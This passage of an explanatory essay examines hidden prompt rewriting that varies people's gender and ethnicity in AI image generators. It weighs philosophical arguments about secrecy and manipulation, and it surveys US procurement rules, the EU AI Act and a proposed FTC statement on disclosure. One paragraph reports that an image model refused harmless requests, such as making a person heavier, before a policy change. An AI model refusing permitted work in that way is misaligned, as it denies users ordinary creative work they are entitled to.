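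Salvaggio proposes three remedies from Nicholas's report on shadow bans for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. Companies should disclose what their hidden practices are and when they use them, use them sparingly, and give independent researchers the data to study them. Thakur, in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*, words the second recommendation more strictly, limiting shadow bans to cases where they are "strictly necessary to protect the safety and integrity of the platform". Nicholas would allow them only against people trying to circumvent moderation, and never to hide policies the public might find objectionable.

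Hidden diversification doesn't meet that condition, because someone who asks for "a doctor" isn't trying to circumvent anything. In the DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI partly satisfied the recommendation to disclose by describing the practice and the kind of prompt that triggered it. A developer could satisfy the recommendation on research by giving vetted researchers a large sample of original and revised prompts, with users' personal details removed.

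The comparison with shadow bans is imperfect, because a shadow ban cuts a person off from an audience, while a rewritten prompt changes a picture that the user sees straight away. Salvaggio thinks shadow prompting is unlikely to be as isolating, but warns that it could still leave users frustrated or paranoid about censorship. Nicholas reports that in a survey of more than 1,000 US social media users, nearly one in ten believed a platform had shadow banned them, and that interviews linked such beliefs to isolation and deep distrust. Some of these users were probably wrong, but they had no way to check.

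### Trade secrets

A good rewriter takes work to build, and in OpenAI's tests, scores varied considerably depending on how the rewriter was set up. A rival that collected thousands of original prompts and their revisions could train its own rewriter on them. This is probably the best commercial reason to withhold revised prompts, though it is an inference.

OpenAI and Google evidently found the risk acceptable, since both returned revised prompts to paying developers, who could have collected them in bulk. The instructions have also been difficult to keep secret. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* printed the text OpenAI had written for ChatGPT, and other writers published it too.

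A company could tell users about diversification without revealing valuable secrets. A competitor who read "We asked for a South Asian woman in her fifties" would learn nothing useful about lighting, composition or training methods. A developer that varies people through post-training could publish the resulting mix without releasing the examples it trained on.

### Fear of political attack

A developer might expect critics to attack it if it announced that it diversifies its images. In *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Étienne Brown doubts that large social media platforms will investigate whether their moderation harms minorities, because they have shown they are willing to cooperate with the Trump administration's agenda against diversity programmes. An image company under similar pressure might quietly diversify the doctors its generator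 depicts, but stop if it had to disclose this. In that case, secrecy would protect the people whom the generator would otherwise leave out.

However, this protection lasts only until users notice the pattern, as they did with Gemini in February 2024. Salvaggio had warned four months earlier that outsiders could not comment on hidden rules until biased images were already circulating.

Secrecy can also encourage false accusations. American conservatives often accuse platforms of censoring them unfairly. Some evidence suggests otherwise, but Brown argues that hidden moderation fuels the suspicion because outsiders can't settle the question. Nicholas adds that politicians have used claims about shadow bans to justify laws in Texas and Florida that he considers overbroad. An image company with nothing to hide could face similar problems if users couldn't find out whether it diversified their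 pictures.

These examples don't prove that hiding always backfires. An intervention that nobody noticed would have caused no scandal, so the known cases are mostly ones where hiding failed. But Nicholas's objection doesn't depend on how likely discovery is. A company that hides a policy because people would object to it denies them the chance to object.

### Could a developer announce the policy?

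Philosophers have proposed testing a hidden policy by asking whether it would still work, and still seem acceptable, if everyone knew about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) traces this test to Immanuel Kant, who held that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the general rule behind an action. Failing the test counts against a rule, although passing it isn't enough to make the rule right.

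Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, applies a similar condition to the basic principles of a society. He imagines people choosing those principles without knowing their own place in it. They must assume that everyone will know the principles as well as if they had all agreed to them. Rawls distinguishes this from everyone following a principle, since people could all do that without that being widely known. The choosers therefore have to consider the effects of making a principle public, including whether it would help people keep cooperating. This condition concerns the foundations of a just society, so it doesn't directly settle how a company should edit prompts.

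In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein apply the idea to ordinary policy with their publicity principle, under which a government shouldn't adopt a policy unless it could, and would, justify it openly to its citizens. A government that hides an indefensible policy risks embarrassment if the policy is exposed. They give more weight to respect, since a government that can't defend its policies openly "treats its citizens as tools for its own manipulation". Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, note that Thaler and Sunstein recommend the principle for the private sector too.

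Diversification itself could pass this test. OpenAI announced it in 2022, and Google defended showing a wide range of people even while apologising for Gemini's historical pictures. But the rule "We diversify pictures of doctors, and we hide it because users would object" would fail, because publishing it would defeat its purpose.

A developer can openly defend its safety filters even if some details stay secret. The encyclopedia gives the example of a police raid on the mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the raid, but the police can openly defend a general policy of surprise raids. Similarly, a developer could announce that it removes politicians' names without publishing every misspelling it looks for.

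Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, defended secrecy more directly, arguing that some acts may be right only if they stay secret, because publicity would change how other people behave. For example, an occasional lie might do good, but openly approving of such lies could weaken the general habit of honesty. A developer could similarly argue that diversified pictures broaden people's idea of a doctor only if viewers don't know about the rule.

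That argument requires evidence that disclosure would destroy the benefit, but the research Michaelsen reviews suggests that disclosure often leaves a default's effect intact. It also requires the intervention to stay secret, and the interventions in DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 both became known.

Hansen and Jespersen think Thaler and Sunstein's principle is too weak, because a government could be willing to defend a policy if challenged and still never disclose it. In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas (2023) separate four meanings of transparency that debates often mix up. The last column applies them to diversification.

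| Kind of transparency | What it requires | Example in an image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical disclosure | The developer could defend the policy, or would be willing to | A company has a public defence ready but hasn't announced the policy |
| Actual disclosure | The developer tells the public or the people affected | A system card describes the policy |
| Hypothetical awareness | A watchful user could easily find out | The revised prompt is one click away |
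| Actual awareness | The user knows | The user has read a label on the picture |

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, argues that a general announcement isn't enough. A government could announce that it will use subliminal images to improve people's diets, but viewers still couldn't tell when it was doing so or whether it had added an advertisement for itself. But in a cafeteria that puts healthy food first, an attentive customer can see the arrangement and work out its purpose. Bovens requires only that any watchful person could unmask each use of the technique, not that there be a sign next to the food. This requirement also protects the minority who never agreed to the technique.

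A system card alone doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't let a watchful user identify which pictures the system changed. A prompt rewriter would meet it by letting users click to see the revised prompt, if they could tell that they should click. Post-training can't meet it, because it leaves no separate change for a user to identify in a single picture.

### Autonomy and manipulation

A person who asks an image generator for "a doctor" leaves the doctor's gender and ethnicity open. A human illustrator would also choose them, usually without asking, and few people would call that manipulation. Hansen and Jespersen reserve the word for attempts to change people's perceptions, choices or behaviour by underhand, deceptive or abusive means. Filling in an unspecified trait doesn't obviously qualify. It comes closer to manipulation if the developer implies that the picture reflects only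 the user's words, or if the system overrides something the user specified.

Developers can also point out that a picture of a doctor has to show some particular person, so no neutral option exists. Thaler and Sunstein make a similar point about nudges: a cafeteria has to put some food first. Hansen and Jespersen reply that a deliberate attempt to influence people carries responsibilities that an accidental arrangement doesn't. A developer that deliberately changes how its generator depicts doctors therefore has more to explain than one that never considered the question, even though the latter's images may be more skewed.

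The purpose of the influence matters too. Bovens is less worried by nudges that help people do what they already want, such as saving for retirement, than by those that serve society at some cost to the person. Diversification often falls into the second group. A user may not mind which doctor appears, but the intervention is meant mainly to benefit other people, so developers can't reasonably claim that the user wanted it all along.

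Users keep some control even when an intervention is hidden. De Marco and Douglas describe an athlete named Jacob, whose employer puts unhealthy snacks at eye level to sell more of them. Jacob looks for something healthy out of habit and easily resists an influence he knows nothing about. Someone who types "a doctor in his sixties" likewise overrides the system's choice of gender and age without having heard of diversification. Secrecy disadvantages users who have no particular doctor in mind but would object to the developer's mix if they knew about it.

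Brown considers a broader right to explanation, which the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has defended. People under an institution's power need to understand its rules to follow them and to challenge mistakes. This right applies only to institutions that people can't easily avoid. Brown finds it plausible that large social media platforms qualify, partly because political candidates can hardly win without them. The case for image generators is weaker, since a user who dislikes how one depicts doctors can try another product or look for a photograph.

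### A switch for making stereotyped pictures

If users could turn diversification off, some would fill websites and presentations with images that repeat the model's stereotypes, even though none of their prompts would look objectionable. Nizam and Davis warn that people could misuse tools that control variation, as do Khanuja and colleagues. This risk is a reason to limit users' control, but not to hide the intervention. A developer can tell users, "We vary the people in your pictures, and you can't turn this off", much as Microsoft told its customers about prompt rewriting for DALL·E 3.

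Users can already request a white male doctor in each prompt, and OpenAI's reasoning about image policy favours giving them more freedom. Joanne Jang led the company's work on model behaviour when it released 4o image generation in March 2025. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang (2025) describes a shift from refusing whole areas of sensitive requests to preventing specific real-world harm. Jang argues that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, and objects to making people justify everyday uses, such as memes, against hypothetical worst cases.

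Jang tried to distinguish real harm from staff members' discomfort. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused requests to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which unintentionally implied that those traits were offensive. The new policy still kept tighter limits for users under 18, and OpenAI was working on better ways to detect harmful uses of hate symbols while allowing educational ones.

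Jang didn't discuss diversification, but someone who accepts this reasoning would probably let users turn it off. The argument is less helpful for choosing the default. Even if OpenAI doesn't judge whether a user may request a white doctor, it must still decide who appears when the user asks only for "a doctor". Weighing each request separately also doesn't easily address harm that builds up across many pictures.

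### People in the pictures and people missing from them

The most serious argument against leaving everything to the user is that other people bear some of the consequences. Ferreira distinguishes two ways that image generators can harm a group. They can demean or stereotype its members, or leave them out of scenes where they belong. If most professionals in the pictures are white men, viewers may come to see white men as the normal case and everyone else as an exception that needs explaining.

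Ferreira's courtroom pictures show how avoiding a stereotype can leave a group underrepresented. All the judges were white, but so were the people on trial, so the pictures avoided the stereotype of a white judge sentencing a Black defendant mostly by leaving Black people out of the courtroom. In the other scenes, women and non-white people appeared much more often as onlookers than as the main character. The only non-white poet was performing at a "cultural festival". The numbers are small, and Ferreira alone judged the race and gender of the people shown.

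Jang explains that OpenAI created an opt-out list so that public figures could decide for themselves whether its models may depict them. Such a list could not work for women or Black people, because nobody can decide for the whole group. An opt-out would also not help people who complain that the pictures already leave them out.

A developer can therefore reasonably keep diversification on by default, and perhaps limit how far users can turn it down, for the sake of people who never see the prompt. But work on representation doesn't always support the interventions that companies choose. Ferreira criticises assigning traits at random as "moving the bump in a carpet", because the images are no longer meant to represent any real place or profession. The right mix of people for an image of a technology conference depends on whether the conference is in Silicon Valley or Nairobi. Salvaggio asks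 what a developer achieves by replacing a stereotyped white man in a lab coat with an equally stereotyped Black woman in a lab coat.

When developers keep interventions secret, the people affected can't join this argument. Brown holds that citizens have a duty to help make their institutions fair, and that companies wrong them by hiding what they would need to know to do so. Schmidt, in *Power to Nudge*, reports a related worry that government nudges are hard to control democratically when people can't easily see them. A label on the user's screen wouldn't solve this, because the people left out of the generated images may never see it.

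They would need figures covering many pictures, such as the share of women among the doctors a generator draws, with and without the intervention. Brown thinks the results of companies' internal research might be enough for the public to judge social media moderation, but doubts companies will do this research voluntarily. Brown therefore suggests letting all users see which penalties a platform has applied to a post or account. Companies that run image generators can't copy this directly, because people's prompts and pictures are often private. Regular statistics from a fixed set of prompts would avoid that problem, and OpenAI showed in 2025 that it could produce them.

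## What do laws and government purchasing rules require to be disclosed?

No US federal rule or EU law appears to specifically require a company to tell users that it varied the people in a picture. The US government asks for documents that may reveal such an intervention from companies that sell it AI. The EU requires a mark showing that AI made the picture, but the mark doesn't have to show how the system chose the people in it. A proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, comes closest to requiring a notice that ordinary users would see.

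### The US executive order of July 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual requests truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

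The order's definition of DEI in AI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which comes close to describing diversification. The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for images. The order doesn't name the model, but the description fits the images Gemini produced in February 2024.

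The second principle also forbids developers from intentionally putting partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". Vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The order tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) where practicable.

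Suppose a federal health agency buys a chat assistant that generates pictures, and the vendor's system prompt tells it to vary the gender and ethnicity of doctors. If an employee asks for a female doctor, the employee's own prompt specifies the gender, so the vendor has nothing further to disclose about it. If the employee asks only for "a doctor", and the agency regards the vendor's instruction as an ideological judgment, the vendor has to make the instruction accessible. Publishing the system prompt might be enough. The order leaves open whether the employee must be able to find the instruction from the picture or whether a page on the vendor's website is enough.

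Disclosure may not be a complete defence, because the exception for it covers only the rule about encoding judgments. The ban on manipulating responses in favour of DEI and the truth-seeking requirement have no such exception. A vendor that openly told its generator to vary the race of the Founding Fathers would still be selling inaccurate pictures. A request for "a doctor" has no historically accurate answer, so compliance would depend on whether the agency saw varied doctors as manipulation of racial representation.

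The order applies only to government purchases, so it gives people who use ChatGPT or Gemini at home no right to see a system prompt. It also says the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

### What vendors must give federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing instructions on December 11, 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

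- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

A vendor could provide all four without revealing that it diversifies the people in its pictures. An agency could have learned about the practice from the DALL·E 3 system card, but the card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 contains nothing on demographic representation.

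An agency may ask for more, depending on how it plans to use a model. OMB's list of further requests includes system prompts, training steps that affect accuracy, content filters, bias test results and any changes made by a reseller. An agency that requested all of this could find an instruction to diversify, and might also learn about post-training.

OMB doesn't mention revised prompts. The nearest item on its list is product features that give "visibility into the provenance of the model's outputs", which an agency could interpret as including a revised prompt beside each picture. OMB also suggests tools that let agencies add their own instructions to the vendor's. The health agency could use such a tool to ask for more variety or less, though the vendor's instruction would remain.

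Vendors give these documents to the agency, which doesn't have to pass them on to its employees or the public. Many agencies buy AI through resellers, and OMB acknowledges that a reseller may have less information than the developer.

The rules cover image generators less firmly than language models, even though the order's first example concerns images. The order defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", which excludes a model that generates only images. ChatGPT and Gemini contain language models, so the rules apply at least to that part of them. For separate image tools, OMB tells agencies to use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to require. The law firm McCarter & English (2026) concludes that the principles are not necessarily limited to language models.

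OMB's memo is in force until December 11, 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and have done so in different ways.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting officers, applies a detailed contract clause to AI systems in general and defines generative AI to include images. Contractors must describe the system prompts that materially affect a model's behaviour, but only if the government asks. They must also give advance notice of certain changes, including changes to training data or safety policies that are likely to affect neutrality. If a contractor breaks these rules and doesn't correct the problem in time, the department can withhold payment.

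*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a later Pentagon memo, dated October 20, that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory. The memo provides contract templates, and the buyers of each system choose which transparency requirements to apply.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many other agencies, has moved away from the order's wording. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the agency's new clause took effect on October 19. The clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. They must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias or makes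 outputs less truthful.

The executive order's exception for judgments accessible to users applies only to the ban that GSA removed, so a GSA contractor may have less reason to put a diversification instruction where users can find it. The contractor must still give the government documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*.

### Do these rules discourage fairness work?

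The order's supporters argue that the government shouldn't buy models that sacrifice accuracy to a social agenda. Wan and colleagues found evidence of such a trade-off in historical pictures, where instructions to diversify named historical groups made DALL·E 3's pictures less accurate.

Critics object mainly to how vague the principles are. In August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three other groups asked GSA to remove them from its draft clause. The draft let the government judge models with its own benchmarks but didn't define terms such as "objectivity" (EPIC, 2026). The groups warned that an administration could use this freedom to pressure developers into changing their models for political reasons. A developer that lost a contract this way could also have to pay to take its system out of service.

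*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that also had major concerns about the draft, which included the principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted their removal from most of the final clause with "Hallelujah" and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. But GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) said could mean very different things to different people.

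Another criticism, from Hickok (2026), is that the rules are too weak because OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. A vendor that chose its own tests could leave out the ones that would reveal how its generator diversifies the people in its images.

The rules allow some fairness work. The Energy Department's clause requires contractors to test for both demographic and ideological bias, and to fix what the government finds. A generator that drew only male doctors could fail such a test. But if the contractor fixed this by instructing the system to vary doctors' gender, another official might call that manipulation of sexual representation.

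The order also treats a deliberate correction differently from the skew it corrects. If a generator draws nine male doctors for every female doctor because of its training data, its developer hasn't intentionally encoded a judgment and has nothing to make accessible under the second principle. A developer that corrects the skew might have encoded one, and so might need to make it accessible. This gives companies a reason to leave the skew uncorrected or to say little about correcting it.

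OpenAI's 2026 system cards omit the race and gender figures that it had reported four months before the order. This is consistent with the concern, but OpenAI hasn't linked the omission to the order and may have had unrelated reasons.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

OMB lets US agencies ask developers about product changes made to comply with rules from any government other than the US federal government, so a developer that changes its product for European law may have to tell a US agency. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more disclosure to the public than the US order does, but of different information.

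Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output in a format that software can read, so that others can detect that AI generated or altered it. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date. The European Commission later proposed extra time for generators already on the market, so the date can depend on when a product was released.

A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply. The first draft, from December 2025, proposed combining metadata with an invisible watermark, a pattern in the picture that software can detect and that may survive a screenshot. The draft also distinguished fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content.

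Suppose a generator makes one picture of a doctor from the user's exact words and another after a rewriter has added "South Asian woman". Article 50 requires the same kind of mark on both. A viewer who checked the marks would learn that AI made both pictures, but not that the system had chosen the second doctor's gender and ethnicity. The marks are invisible, so most viewers wouldn't learn that AI made the pictures unless an app or website displayed the marks.

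Article 50 also requires a disclosure that people can see, but only for deep fakes. These are AI-made images, recordings or videos that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. Whoever uses the system must make the disclosure, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A picture of an invented doctor usually isn't a deep fake. A photorealistic picture of a real battle might be, in which case a company that published it would have to disclose that AI had made it, but not that the system had varied the soldiers' ethnicities.

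The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, which can include large image generators, to keep technical documentation on their training methods and main design choices. Regulators can request this documentation and could learn from it about post-training that varies the people in pictures. Developers must also tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do, and publish a summary of the training data. Neither duty requires them to show users a revised prompt.

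System prompts are harder to reach this way, because a company can add one to a finished model when it builds a product. Another voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 for general-purpose models, asks developers of the most powerful ones to include the system prompt in a report to the EU's AI Office. Users don't receive that report, and it might not include an instruction given only to a separate prompt rewriter.

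The Act also bans some manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only where they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A picture of a doctor who isn't what the user expected is very unlikely to meet that test. Under EU law, then, a company can mark every picture correctly without telling users that it diversifies them.

### Undisclosed changes and US consumer protection

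The FTC's proposal addresses hidden changes more directly. In December 2025, Trump ordered the agency to explain how consumer law applies when state laws require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) identifies the order as Executive Order 14365. The FTC published its proposed statement on July 1, 2026.

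Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct. The FTC (2026) argues that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. The FTC's examples include building in "equity" goals without telling users. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's summary of the reasoning, AI companies promise to try to give the most accurate answer, consumers rely on that promise, and a company breaks it by steering the system towards a hidden goal.

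Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the proposal covers deliberate choices, not ordinary mistakes. If a user asked for a German soldier of 1943 and a hidden instruction produced a picture of an Asian woman, the FTC would have a fairly strong argument that this was deceptive, because the user could reasonably expect historical accuracy. If a flaw in the model produced the same picture, the proposal wouldn't treat it as deception.

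The argument is weaker for the prompt "a doctor" because a picture of a woman is as accurate as a picture of a man, and the user didn't request either. The FTC would have to argue that users expect the system not to add goals beyond the user's, and that they would care if they knew it did. The FTC's "equity" example suggests it might make this argument.

A company could avoid the problem by telling users about its model's aims. The summary in the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts such statements if they are truthful and make clear that the company is putting other objectives ahead of what consumers requested or would expect. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the standard as "clear, conspicuous, and adequate disclosures". According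 to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*, companies would also have to make these disclosures repeatedly.

A sentence beside the picture might meet that standard, but a system card or a revised prompt that users must click to see probably wouldn't. To be safe, a company might say bluntly, "We vary the people in your pictures, even when you haven't asked us to."

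The proposal isn't binding law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, and that this one emphasises disclosure over prohibition. The FTC took comments until July 31. It is unconfirmed whether the agency has since adopted a final version, but companies can already treat the proposal as a sign of what it might pursue under Section 5.

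FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson says the plan protects against "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Civil rights and consumer groups see it as an attack on efforts to reduce bias. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations urged the FTC to withdraw it. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center objects that the FTC treats attempts to remove bias as making systems less accurate and even deceiving consumers. Writing for EFF, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

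Not all of these objections are reasons against telling users about diversification. A company could label its pictures and still vary the people in them. But the proposal, like the executive order, would burden a company that corrects a skew more than one that doesn't.

The FTC also says that obeying a state law is no defence for deceiving consumers, and that federal law overrides a state law that requires deception. Its main example is Colorado's AI Act, which it describes as "recently revised". Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the regulations at the centre of the dispute. Those regulations concerned AI output that could lead to decisions against people, so they had little to do with who appears in a generated picture of a doctor.

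### Who would see the disclosures

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Who is bound | What must be disclosed | Would an ordinary user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319, in force | Federal agencies, and their language-model vendors through contracts | Intentional ideological judgments that the user didn't prompt | Possibly, if they use the agency's system and the vendor publishes its instructions |
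| OMB guidance, in force until December 2027 unless changed | The same, plus image tools "where practicable" | Basic documents, and system prompts if the agency asks | Only what the vendor or agency publishes |
| GSA clause, in force since October 2026 | Contractors that supply AI under it | Test methods on request, and changes that materially increase bias | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50, with possible extra time for older products | Providers of generators, and professional users who make deep fakes | That AI made or altered the picture | Yes for deep fakes, otherwise usually only with software, and never that people were varied |
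| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules, in force | Developers of those models | Training methods and design choices to regulators, and a public summary of training data | Only the summary |
| FTC statement, proposed, with final adoption unconfirmed | Companies that market AI systems | Deliberate steering away from what users request or expect | Yes, if companies follow it |
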